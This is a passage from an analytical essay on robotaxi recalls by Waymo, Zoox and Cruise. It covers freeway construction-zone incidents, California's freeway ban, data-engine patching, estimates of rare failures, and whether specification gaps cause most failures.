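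Slowing down also makes remote assistance more useful. If an assistant took ten seconds to assess the scene and respond, a car at 60 mph would travel about 270 metres in that time and could easily reach workers.

Sources appear to conflict on when Waymo returned to freeways. According to the filing, Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, began to resume freeway operations on 25 June and finished the updates by 29 June. But Holt (2026), in *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*, reported the return on 29 July. The next day, KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) listed Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, while Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, expected Bay Area freeway rides "in the coming days".

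Waymo gave the June date on 2 July, after the fact, so it cannot be a missed forecast. Most likely, limited freeway driving resumed in June, perhaps without paying passengers, and public rides returned from late July, though none of these sources confirms this.

### Eleven more entries

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers. On 6 November the company made a change to limit the problem. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, calls it a software update meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) describes it as a change to the operational design domain, which fits the quoted purpose better. Three days after the change, three more cars drove into lanes closed with cones.

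California's DMV gives a date that seems to conflict with this sequence. Its spokesperson said three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* places that incident on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The two accounts could describe the same cars, since the filing also lists three entries, though on 9 November.

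They more likely describe two separate events. The Burlingame entries on 5 November would then be three of the eight entries in the filing's first period, and would explain why Waymo tightened its limits the next day. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) gives some support for a single event on 9 November, because it reported on 17 November that the Burlingame incident had happened "last week". However, it gave the same timing for another incident that the DMV dates to 6 November, so the phrase may be imprecise. The total is 11 entries in either case.

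On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086, covering 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles. It did not yet have a final remedy, so it kept its cars off freeways in the meantime. This limit is much easier to enforce than the 6 November limit because a map shows which roads are freeways, while crews can close a lane or move the cones overnight.

### Were the later entries performance failures?

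By October, Waymo had named construction zones in a recall, changed the software's priorities and reported better recognition of the zones, so it could no longer have overlooked them. Its requirements must therefore have covered closed construction lanes in some form, and a car that met them would normally have stayed out. The later entries into construction zones are best classified as performance failures at the level of the whole vehicle.

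The reported wording of the November filing supports this. Wilkins quotes a description of the cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes the words to the California DMV but links them to the recall filing, which is the more likely source. The quoted phrase doesn't mention misplaced priorities, so the June change may have fixed those. But "failing to avoid" could also describe a car that recognised the closure and responded wrongly, so the evidence for a pure recognition failure is incomplete.

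One argument for a remaining gap is that the November recall concerns closed lanes, while the June recall concerned construction zones. Crews can also close a lane for a crash or debris. If the June requirements applied only where the software detected construction, a car could have met them and still entered a lane closed for another reason. This might explain some of the eight entries up to 6 November, but not the Burlingame entries or the three on 9 November, when the lanes were closed for construction.

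Construction zones also vary widely. One closure may begin with a sign on a ramp, another with a line of cones slanting across a lane at night. A rule to stay out of lanes closed by cones is specific enough to test, but a learned component that passes with one arrangement of cones can fail with another. Its developers may have trained it on too few arrangements, which would be a gap at the component level, but the written rule alone would still not have been enough to produce the desired behaviour.

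By then, Waymo had tried at least three times to prevent entries: the changes after Phoenix, the June update and the 6 November limit. The filing doesn't describe how the company tested the June update. Waymo's cars might have passed tests of the spring layouts and then encountered different layouts, or the tests might have been too few to reveal an occasional error. The public record doesn't show which explanation is correct, though the answer affects whether repeated patches would eventually lead to safe behaviour.

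The counts also don't show that the June update failed completely. Eleven entries in the autumn, compared with 13 in the spring, would be an improvement if the cars passed many more closures in the autumn. Freeway service had expanded to Miami in May and Austin in September, so the cars probably encountered more closures. Waymo hasn't published how many closures its cars passed correctly in either period.

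### The traffic break on Interstate 280

On 6 November, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that debris could be cleared. In this manoeuvre, called a traffic break, patrol cars slow or block all the lanes to leave an empty stretch of road ahead. A driverless Waymo car tried to get past them. Rivers reports that it briefly used the shoulder. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), several officers had to block the car's path, and the highway patrol had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

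Driving software can register a traffic break as a few slow vehicles with an empty road ahead, which is ordinarily a good reason to overtake. But the patrol cars' movements are an order to everyone behind them, like an officer's hand signal. The incident therefore resembles the problem with police hand signals in recall 26E087 more than a failure to notice cones.

Waymo's June remedy might not have applied to the traffic break on Interstate 280, because it improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and the officers were clearing debris. This suggests that the requirements omitted the situation, but Waymo very likely had broader requirements for police vehicles. If they required the car to stay behind patrol cars that were controlling traffic, this was a performance failure. If they covered only yielding to a police car that needed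 to pass, the traffic break was missing from them. The correct classification is "unknown" until Waymo explains what the software recognised and what it was required to do.

### California's freeway ban and Waymo's reply

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on California freeways. It called the vehicles an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they repeatedly entered construction zones where people and equipment were present. The agency noted that the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. According to Freedom Bunker, rules adopted in April allow the DMV to impose targeted restrictions, so Waymo could continue driving on surface streets. In 2023, by contrast, the state suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits.

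Waymo replied that the entries on US Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries. It also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company also suspended freeway service in its other markets, which California's order did not require.

The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the entries were safe. If each entry had a one in ten chance of ending in a collision, the chance of seeing none in 11 independent entries would still be about 31% (0.9^11). Several cars may have entered the same closure, which would make the evidence even weaker. Waymo claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers, but that figure is an average over all of its driving, and the cars could still handle one uncommon situation badly.

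The phrase "largely isolated incidents" is harder to defend. There were eleven entries in 40 days, after the company had already recalled its fleet for similar behaviour, which better fits the DMV's description of a recurring problem. The DMV was also entitled to act before anyone was hurt, since road workers have little protection from a car that enters their lane at speed.

The restriction will remain until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, but the published conditions do not set a failure rate or a number of tests. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 independent closures without entering any, while keeping the software essentially unchanged. As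 of 30 November 2026, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy and that its freeway trips remained suspended.

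## Writing requirements after the incident: fleet data and software patches

Waymo changed its freeway software in June 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and had to start another fix in November. Developers of learned driving software correct most problems this way, by collecting examples of what went wrong, training the software on them, testing the new version and sending it to the fleet. Engineers call this repeating process a data engine.

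### The steps of a data engine

Suppose a robotaxi brakes late for a pickup that a tow truck is pulling at an angle. The developer's response typically has six steps:

1. A trigger flags the event. A trigger is a small automatic check, such as "the car braked hard" or "the vehicle ahead ended up more than a metre from its predicted path".
2. Engineers search the fleet's logs for similar scenes, including ones the car handled well.
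3. People or large offline models label the scenes. They can use the end of a recording to work out what the pickup was doing at the beginning, which the car could not do at the time.
4. Engineers add the labelled scenes to the training data and retrain the model.
5. They run the new version in simulation, both on the pickup scenes and on a library of old cases. The check on old cases is a regression test, which looks for anything that used to work and no longer does.
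6. They install the release on part of the fleet, watch for problems, and then install it on the rest.

Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described such a process in a 2021 conference talk. His team wanted to estimate the distance and speed of other vehicles using only cameras, and wrote 221 triggers to find scenes where the estimates might be wrong. One trigger fired when camera and radar readings differed, another when a detected object flickered in and out. The team went through this process seven times. Each time, it ran the new network in customers' cars without letting it control them, to find where it still failed.

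A Tesla usually has a human driver whose braking or steering can reveal a mistake, but an empty robotaxi doesn't. In Waymo's 2025 account of its driving software, a learned model called the Critic reviews the fleet's driving and flags moments when a car drove poorly. Waymo generates better alternatives for those moments, trains on them, and uses the Critic again to check the fix in simulation. The Critic's criteria for poor driving are therefore also a kind of specification, because it wouldn't flag a car for passing a stopped school bus if it rated that as normal.

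Simulators can test a patch by replaying recorded drives, but the other road users in a recording react to what the old software did. If the patched car brakes earlier, the car behind would follow its recorded path and drive straight through it, so the simulator has to generate a new reaction. The test's accuracy then depends on how realistically the simulator models the driver behind.

### The patch as a late requirement

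A patch can supply everything a requirement needs. The incident provides the situation, the description of the fix specifies the behaviour, and the regression test serves as the check. On this view, a developer with a data engine still writes requirements, but some of them are written after the need for them becomes clear from the cars' driving.

Waymo's fix for school buses fits this description well. In NHTSA's recall report on the buses, Waymo says the new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with active signals. This specifies a circumstance and a response, so a test team could check it with a bus. One of the remedies for the utility pole is just as concrete. In NHTSA's recall report on the pole, Waymo promised to map a hard road edge between each pole and the drivable surface, which someone could verify pole by pole.

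The descriptions of other remedies are much less detailed. According to NHTSA's recall report on freeway construction, the software is supposed to slow the car when it detects that it "may be in a construction zone", but the report gives neither a speed nor the confidence level the detection requires. For gates and chains, Waymo told NHTSA that collisions had become much less likely, but this describes a result rather than a rule for the software. For the towed pickup, the field in NHTSA's form for how the remedy differs from the old software contains only one sentence, saying that the remedy came in a new release.

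Waymo may have written precise requirements internally for all of these. Its tests are equally hard to assess from outside, because it mentions "successful validation" of the school bus fix and calls the pole update "fully-validated" without describing the tests for either.

Requirements often come from accidents. Building codes grew out of fires, and much of aviation's rulebook came from crashes. But any builder can read a building code and learn what it requires, even without having had a fire. A competitor that reads Waymo's filing on the pickup learns that vehicles towed at an angle are a problem, but not what its own cars should do.

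### What retraining leaves unwritten

The comparison with requirements works less well when the fix is retraining. Suppose engineers add 5,000 recordings of towed pickups to the training data, and the new model passes on 500 others that were not used in training. The engineers have good evidence about pickups like those in the recordings, but they still have no statement of which towed vehicles the model now handles.

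The model may have learned that any towed vehicle can stay at an angle to the tow truck, or it may have learned only to keep clear of pickups that face backwards. In the second case, a van towed the same way would still be a problem. Either model would pass the 500 tests. Engineers can tell them apart by testing a towed van, but only if somebody thinks to include one, and perhaps also a horsebox or a bus towed with its front wheels off the ground.

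The retrained network contains no written rule that a reviewer could read to check whether vans are included. The developer can write a separate requirement, such as "stay one metre away from every part of a towed vehicle", but has to test the model to find out how closely it meets it.

This is also why a regression library is an incomplete record of what a developer has learned. It stores scenes and the criteria for passing each one, but not which other situations the lesson from each scene applies to.

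### From first event to recall

Waymo's recall filings contain enough dates to measure how quickly the company writes these late requirements. The table shows the number of days from the first event that Waymo or NHTSA has identified. Because the filings are hard to find, the dates for hand signals come from AutoSpies and The Straits Times. Those for closed lanes come mostly from Rivers, and the date of the 6 November change comes from Wilkins.

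| Recall | First known event | First protective change | Software fix begins to reach cars | Decision to recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | 11 December 2023 | Day 9 | Day 9 | Day 58 |
| Utility pole | 21 May 2024 | Day 0 (map) | Day 8 | Day 15 |
| Gates and chains | 4 December 2022 | Not dated | Day 704 (final release) | Day 879 |
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | Day 44 | Day 44 | Day 71 |
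| Flooded road | 20 April 2026 | Day 0 (operating limit) | None announced | Day 4 |
| Freeway construction | 11 April 2026 | Day 9 or later (freeway limit) | Day 66 | Day 58 |
| Officers' hand signals | 8 May 2026 | About day 130 | About day 130 | Not public (filed on day 195) |
| Closed freeway lanes | 1 October 2026 or soon after | About day 36 (partial limit), then about day 41 (California's freeway ban) | None by 30 November | Not public (filed about day 49) |

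The filing on the pickup gives the date of the decision as 7 February 2023, before the collision happened. The year is evidently a misprint for 2024.

In the pickup and school bus cases, Waymo had finished updating every car before it decided on a recall. But in the flood case, it decided on a recall after four days with only an operating limit in place.

The delay for gates and chains looks long partly because it is counted from the earliest collision that NHTSA cited. One collision with a chain may look like bad luck, and a developer may see the pattern only after several. The school bus case had a similar but shorter lag, since Waymo's engineers did not find the cause until October.

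The delay before a software fix is better measured in miles than in days, because the fleet keeps driving while its engineers work. About 130 days passed between the collision at the junction with the hidden officer and the first update. At four million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace that spring, the fleet would have driven about 74 million miles in that time with software that could lose track of an officer's order.

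Waymo would have lost very little by keeping its cars away from junctions that the police had announced they would control. It could argue that stopping the whole service, by contrast, would have been worse than continuing it. By its own estimate, at four million miles a week, its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days compared with human drivers. If that is right, and people would otherwise have driven the same miles, a pause of 130 days would have led to about 16 more serious-injury crashes.

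### How often a fleet meets a rare situation

Waymo's fleet had driven more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026) and 271.3 million by the end of June (Waymo safety page). It drove about 51 million miles in those 13 weeks, or just under four million a week. If a situation occurs on average once every *D* miles and the fleet drives *m* miles a week, the fleet encounters it about once every *D*/*m* weeks.

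| Situation occurs once in | Average wait at 4 million miles a week | Average wait at 6 million | Expected encounters in 271 million miles | Chance of no encounter yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million miles | 2.5 weeks | 12 days | 27 | Almost none |
| 100 million miles | 25 weeks | 17 weeks | 2.7 | 7% |
| 1 billion miles | 4.8 years | 3.2 years | 0.27 | 76% |

The column for six million miles a week shows the effect of a modest expansion. The last column gives e^(−M/D), the chance of no encounter in *M* miles, using the same formula as for crash-free miles.

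Waymo describes its 220 million miles as more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, or a little under 900,000 miles per lifetime. At that rate, about one driver in twelve would ever encounter a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles. Most people who encounter one have never seen it before, but they usually manage because they know what a flood or a police officer is from the rest of their lives. A fleet encounters the same situation every few weeks, and software that handles it badly will keep doing so until someone changes the software.

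The data engine also depends on frequent encounters. If a situation occurred once in 10 million miles, the fleet would collect about 20 examples a year, enough for engineers to recognise a pattern but perhaps too few for retraining without simulated variations. If it occurred once in a billion miles, engineers would probably have to fix the problem from a single example.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

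A developer can estimate how many surprises remain without knowing what they are. The method, called the Good-Turing estimate after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the kinds of event that have occurred exactly once:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen once / total number of events

A kind of situation that appears only once in a log could easily have been missed. If a log contains many such kinds, many others are probably missing from it, whereas few are likely to be missing if every kind has appeared ten times.

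As an invented example, suppose engineers sort 400 unusual encounters from 20 million miles of driving into kinds, and 60 kinds occur exactly once. The chance that the next unusual encounter is of a new kind is then about 60/400, or 15%. New kinds would appear at a rate of about 60 per 20 million miles, or one every 333,000 miles, so a fleet driving four million miles a week would meet about 12 each week. If only four kinds had occurred once, the chance would be about 1%, and a new kind would appear less than once a week.

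The estimate depends on what counts as one kind of scene. If "towed vehicle" is one kind, a pickup towed backwards with its wheels turned doesn't count as new. If each towing arrangement is a separate kind, the log contains many kinds seen only once, and the estimate rises. A sensible grouping would put two scenes together when the software handles both in the same way, but the developers of a learned model don't know in advance which scenes those are.

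The events also have to be independent. Seven Waymo cars driving between the same cones on one night are closer to one event than to seven. And engineers have to count encounters rather than failures. If they fix each problem after its first failure, and the fix works, every kind of failure will have occurred exactly once, and the formula will predict that all future failures will be new. That may be true, but it doesn't indicate how many failures to expect.

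### Koopman's heavy tail

Philip Koopman has argued since 2018 that a developer who finds surprises by driving and fixes them one at a time may reach a point where further fixes barely improve safety. His argument depends on the remaining danger being heavy-tailed, meaning that a large share of it comes from a huge number of kinds of surprise, each extremely rare.

He illustrates it with two systems that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. Both drive a billion miles, and their developers fix every surprise that occurs.

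| | 100 kinds, each once in 100 million miles | 100,000 kinds, each once in 100 billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises during the billion miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of kinds seen | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises afterwards | Very long | About 1.01 million miles |

In the right-hand column, the developers have done a thousand repairs and the system is hardly any safer. More generally, if kind *i* occurs at a rate of λ_i per mile and the developers fix each kind perfectly the first time it occurs, the rate of surprises left after *M* miles is

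R(M) = Σ λ_i e^(−λ_i M)

The terms for common kinds quickly shrink toward zero, but the terms for kinds so rare that λ_i M is much smaller than 1 barely shrink. If there are enough of these rare kinds, the total stays high.

A developer with good logs could check which column its system belongs in by using the Good-Turing count, the number of kinds of surprise that occur exactly once. Over a billion miles, there are almost no such kinds in the left-hand column, while they account for almost all of the thousand surprises in the right-hand column. Waymo has the logs but hasn't published such a count, and its recalls can't replace it because they include only problems serious enough to report.

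Developers can reasonably reply that the kinds of surprise are not really separate. The formula assumes that fixing one does nothing for the others, but a learned model that has seen a few vehicles towed at odd angles may also handle many arrangements it hasn't seen. If each repair also removed 50 neighbouring kinds, the thousand repairs in Koopman's second system could remove about half of the 100,000, as long as the neighbours didn't overlap. Waymo is counting on similar generalization when it uses a vision-language model to interpret unfamiliar scenes.

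A car can also respond safely to something it doesn't recognise by slowing down and keeping clear of it. This works in a large share of rare situations, without anyone having to list them. It works much less well where stopping is itself dangerous, as on a freeway or in front of an ambulance.

Over more than 270 million miles, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or worse. If rare surprises were making its cars as dangerous as human drivers, these figures should show it by now. But they count only crashes, so they leave out a car that drives past a stopped school bus or through a line of cones and hits nobody. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also says in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that constant software changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past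 miles.

The disagreement depends on how far a repair carries over to situations nobody has tried, and neither side can settle that by argument. The two freeway recalls of 2026 are a discouraging example, since the June changes did not carry over to all of the closures that the cars met in the autumn. But one type of situation can't show what is normal, and looking only at recalls leaves out the repairs that did carry over.

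### New cities and new kinds of road

All of these estimates assume that next month's driving will resemble last month's. A company breaks that assumption when it expands to new cities. Waymo opened its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). A log from Phoenix could contain no snowploughs even if every kind of situation in it occurred more than once.

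A new kind of road can add new objects and also change how a car needs to respond to familiar ones. As CBS News reported, Waymo expanded freeway driving in 2025, and the recall over freeway construction followed the next year. Its cars had met plenty of cones on city streets, but the response used there didn't suit freeways, where cones come up at 60 mph, a ramp sign may be the only early warning, and stopping to ask for help is dangerous.

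An average safety record is a poor guide to safety in a new place. Waymo's latest figures cover five metropolitan areas, so they include few of the cities it has entered recently. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in four cities. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile overall but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Austin was a new market then and probably contributed few of the miles, so the result there is uncertain, which makes it harder to decide whether the cars are ready for the next city.

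A developer can limit the problem by driving in a new city with safety drivers before opening service there, as Waymo does. This finds the common differences but misses most of the rare ones because, by the arithmetic above, 100,000 miles of preparation gives only a 1% chance of meeting a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles.

### Patches that introduce faults

The update that led to the school bus violations was meant to improve predictions of what other road users intend to do. Such side effects are hard to avoid in a learned system, because retraining a network to handle towed pickups changes weights that it also uses for buses and bicycles, and other parts of the software rely on its output.

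Written requirements have a similar problem, because each new one can conflict with those already there. A set of *n* requirements contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 requirements give 4,950 pairs to check and 200 give 19,900. Most pairs never apply in the same scene, but a developer that adds a requirement after every incident will eventually write two that do.

The rarer the original problem, the harder it is for a patch to be worth the risk. Suppose a patch removes a failure that occurs once in 100 million miles and has a probability *q* of introducing one that occurs once in 10 million. The expected change in the failure rate per mile is

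−1/100,000,000 + *q*/10,000,000

This is an improvement only if *q* is below 10%, or below 1% for a problem that occurs once in a billion miles. The calculation treats both failures as equally harmful, so a developer might still accept a larger *q* to prevent a death. But it shows how a company could make no overall progress even if every patch fixed the problem it was meant to fix.

Regression tests keep *q* down for scenes already in the library, but they do little to catch faults in scenes nobody has stored. For those faults, the developer depends on the gradual rollout. If a new release runs on 5% of a fleet that drives four million miles a week, those cars cover 200,000 miles in the first week. A fault that occurs once in a million miles has an 18% chance of appearing in that time. The first school bus event that Waymo has traced to its August 2025 release happened after the release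 was in wide use, too late for the gradual rollout to contain the fault.

A company that knows its cars may drive into a pole has good reason to hurry, but a hurried patch is the most likely to contain a new fault. A slower rollout would catch more such faults but leave the old one in the fleet for longer. Waymo took five days to install its software fix for the utility pole across the fleet and seven weeks to install the one for gates and chains. The filings don't explain the difference.

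## Do unspecified situations cause most failures of learned driving systems?

A developer can spend its engineers' time looking for situations that the requirements omit, or making the software better at meeting the requirements it already has. The right balance depends partly on which kind of failure is more common. People who expect specification gaps to be the main problem in learned driving systems can argue from three premises:

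1. Errors in requirements caused most serious failures of conventional software.
2. Training leaves much of the intended behaviour unstated, so gaps multiply and stay hidden.
3. The documented driving incidents fit this pattern.

Situations missing from the requirements contributed to about a quarter of the fifteen robotaxi recalls classified below. The share would exceed half only if nearly every doubtful case also involved one. This evidence supports a weaker claim than the conclusion that such situations cause most failures.

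Gaps in the requirements could cause the most incidents, the most harm, or the most repeat incidents, and the answer can differ for each measure. A car that brakes for every plastic bag fails daily but may never hurt anyone, while a car with no rule about a person underneath it may fail that way once in several years and kill someone. This section mainly counts failures because the claim is about "most failures", but harm and recurrence are worth checking too.

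### Requirements errors in conventional software

In 1993 Robyn Lutz, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, published a study of software errors that testers had found on the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She examined those that could have had significant or catastrophic effects, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a summary of her paper, describes her method as asking "why" three times: what was wrong in the program, what human mistake had put it there, and what in the development process had made the mistake likely.

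About half of the errors (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo) involved functions that existed but behaved wrongly. The rest were missing operations, wrong limits or conditions, and mismatches with other parts of the spacecraft. The mismatches came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams. The other errors arose mainly because developers had not recognised or understood a requirement. Lutz concluded that safety-related errors tended to start with inadequate requirements, whereas less serious errors more often started in the design.

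Lutz's finding covers more than specification gaps. A programmer who misreads a clear requirement produces a performance failure, but Lutz would count it as an error in recognising requirements. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related recognition errors. Her sample also came from only two spacecraft, and testers caught the errors before any could cause an accident.

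Errors that survive testing are a closer match for driving incidents. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, studied 189 critical anomalies that occurred on seven spacecraft after launch. In 44 of these cases the response concerned the onboard software:

| Response | Cases |
|---|---|
| Correct the code | 15 |
| Write a new requirement | 11 |
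| Correct the design logic | 9 |
| Other or unclassified | 9 |

None of the responses corrected an existing requirement. Seven of the new requirements dealt with rare events, such as debris that interfered with a spacecraft's ability to determine its position. The other four made up for hardware problems, such as a damaged solar panel. Testing had apparently removed most of the wrong requirements but had not revealed the missing ones, as we would expect from the argument about driving. Even so, corrections to code and design outnumbered new requirements by 24 to 11.

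The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, analysed 34 incidents involving control systems and assigned each a primary cause. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the percentages, from which the number of incidents can be calculated.

| Stage where the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
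| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Specification is the largest category in HSE's *Out of control* (2003), but it accounts for less than half of the 34 incidents. If the incidents were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be between 29% and 61%. They were probably not random, because the booklet uses case studies to show that people could have prevented obvious defects. Its analysis also dates from the first edition, in 1995. HSE later planned a successor with more incidents, according to *Learning from incidents* (2002).

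A newer collection, Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, nine-tenths of them in aerospace. Prokop attributes 40% of the incidents to missing code, which resulted from missing requirements and unanticipated situations. She considers 16% to be "unknown-unknowns" that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

An error counted as absent code if adding some code could have averted the problem. This test is generous, because after an accident people can nearly always think of a check to add. It is also too narrow in one respect. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a mix-up between metric and imperial units, which Prokop classes as a data error with no missing code. Lutz might have called it a mismatch between teams. Prokop warns that the categories are subjective, and she doubts that anyone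 would have written requirements detailed enough to prevent many of these errors.

Some accident reports can't help settle the question. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson found that several spacecraft accident reports implicated the software but included no investigation of how it was developed.

The first premise is therefore too strong. Inadequate requirements were a leading cause of serious failures in conventional software, and the largest in the HSE sample. But in the studies that separate specification from other causes, its share ranges from 25% to 44%, and the studies count somewhat different things.

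### Does training multiply the gaps?

The best argument for the second premise starts with the point that learned driving systems have no written rules for a reviewer to check. Developers train these systems on examples instead of making thousands of explicit decisions, most of which are never stated.

There are far more possible scenes than anyone could list. If a scene has ten features, such as the weather, the type of road and who is directing traffic, and each can take four values, there are 4^10, or about a million, combinations. The training data will lack many of the rare ones. Tests drawn from the same driving logs will tend to lack them too, so a network can do well in testing and still have gaps that only an incident reveals.

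Developers of conventional software also discover requirements late. Lutz and Mikulski (2004) observe in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that discovery continues "into deployment and beyond" for spacecraft and similar systems. Training therefore didn't create the problem, though it probably makes it worse.

More gaps in the requirements do not necessarily lead to more failures, because a missing requirement causes a failure only when the software also responds wrongly. A hand-written program that meets an unlisted situation falls back on a default, as Uber's software did when it treated unclassified objects as stationary. A learned network can respond sensibly to a scene that nobody listed if the scene is similar enough to its training examples.

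Suppose that requirements fail to cover a share *u* of the situations a fleet meets, and that the software fails in those situations with probability *f*ᵤ. In covered situations, it fails with probability *f*꜀. The share of failures that occur in uncovered situations is then

*u f*ᵤ / (*u f*ᵤ + (1 − *u*) *f*꜀)

This is more than half only if *f*ᵤ/*f*꜀ is greater than (1 − *u*)/*u*.

| Share of situations without coverage | How many times more often the software must fail in them for gaps to cause most failures |
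|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

Such ratios are possible. A mature robotaxi might mishandle an ordinary red light once in ten million encounters but an officer's contradictory signal once in a hundred. Training can raise *u* because developers write down fewer situations, but it can also lower *f*ᵤ if the network generalises well. The second premise includes only the rise in *u*.

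Training also makes it harder to guarantee specified behaviour, such as staying out of closed lanes however the cones are arranged. This raises *f*꜀ and produces more performance failures. A developer that switched from hand-written code to learning could therefore have more gaps in its requirements even though those gaps caused a smaller share of its failures.

### Zoox's recalls

Recalls are the easiest way to test whether the driving record fits the argument, because the filings usually describe a defect and its remedy. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, filed five recalls between March 2025 and July 2026.

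The first recall followed two incidents, according to The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025). The official summary, reproduced in *Ads software may cause unexpected hard braking* (2025), describes cars that might brake hard when a motorcyclist approached fast from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. The requirements might have called for braking for the cyclist. The summary doesn't indicate whether the software misjudged the riders or followed a badly chosen rule, so the cause is "unknown".

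On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi and a passenger car collided in Las Vegas. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox says the problem arises when another car creeps out of a driveway and then stops. At speeds above 40 mph, the software could predict with too much confidence that the other car would keep moving, plan a path based on that prediction, and then be unable to avoid a collision. This is a performance failure, because the system was almost certainly required not to hit a car emerging from a driveway.

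The same recall shows that the remedy test can mislead when applied to a temporary measure. Two days after the collision, Zoox resumed driverless service but kept its cars off faster roads in Las Vegas while it corrected the software. It lifted that restriction once the whole fleet had the update a week later. Judging by the restriction alone, an investigator would wrongly attribute the crash to a missing operating limit.

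On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider ran into a stopped Zoox car in San Francisco and fell beside it. The car then started to move but didn't touch the rider. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the software could lose track of a person lying right beside the car when the car was stopped or moving at less than 0.5 m/s. Zoox argues that the risk doesn't arise at higher speeds, partly because a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff. Zoox doesn't explain why the car moved despite the impact with the scooter.

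Zoox's robotaxi lost track of the rider, which was a performance failure. But Cruise's robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian 19 months earlier, and Koopman's proposed rule that a car shouldn't move after a crash until it has accounted for everyone nearby would have covered both cases. If Zoox had no such rule, its requirements also had a gap.

From August to December 2025, Zoox identified 62 occasions when its cars had unnecessarily crossed a lane line at or near a junction. In some cases, a car could stop in front of oncoming traffic, but none led to a collision. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists several causes, among them mislabelled double-parked vehicles and "poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic". The wording suggests performance failures, but some of the 62 may have involved a conflict between a rule to clear the junction and a rule to stay out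 of the oncoming lane. Zoox's first update, in November, addressed only some of the events.

The fifth recall followed an incident on 20 June 2026, when an empty Zoox car entered a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, with no cones around it. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with help from remote staff. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox says its update "enhances existing capability" to detect and respond to heavy smoke. The requirements therefore probably covered smoke already, and the software failed to meet them. But they may have required the car to treat smoke only as an obstacle to visibility, not as a sign of an emergency scene.

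### Fifteen recalls and the three tests

The table applies the coverage, compliance and remedy tests to eight recalls by Waymo, five by Zoox and two by Cruise. "G" means a test points to a specification gap, "P" means it points to a performance failure, and "?" means the evidence is unclear. The classifications apply to the whole vehicle. Those for Waymo's last two recalls rely on published summaries of the filings.

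| Recall | Coverage | Compliance | Remedy | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, articulated bus (2023) | P | P | ? | Performance failure |
| Cruise, pedestrian dragging (2023) | P | P | ? | Performance failure |
| Waymo, towed pickup (2024) | P | P | ? | Performance failure |
| Waymo, utility pole (2024) | P | P | ? | Performance failure, doubtful |
| Zoox, hard braking (2025) | ? | ? | ? | Unknown |
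| Zoox, car leaving a driveway (2025) | P | P | ? | Performance failure |
| Waymo, gates and chains (2025) | P | P | ? | Performance failure |
| Zoox, fallen scooter rider (2025) | P | ? | ? | Performance failure, doubtful |
| Waymo, school buses (2025) | P | G | G | Gap |
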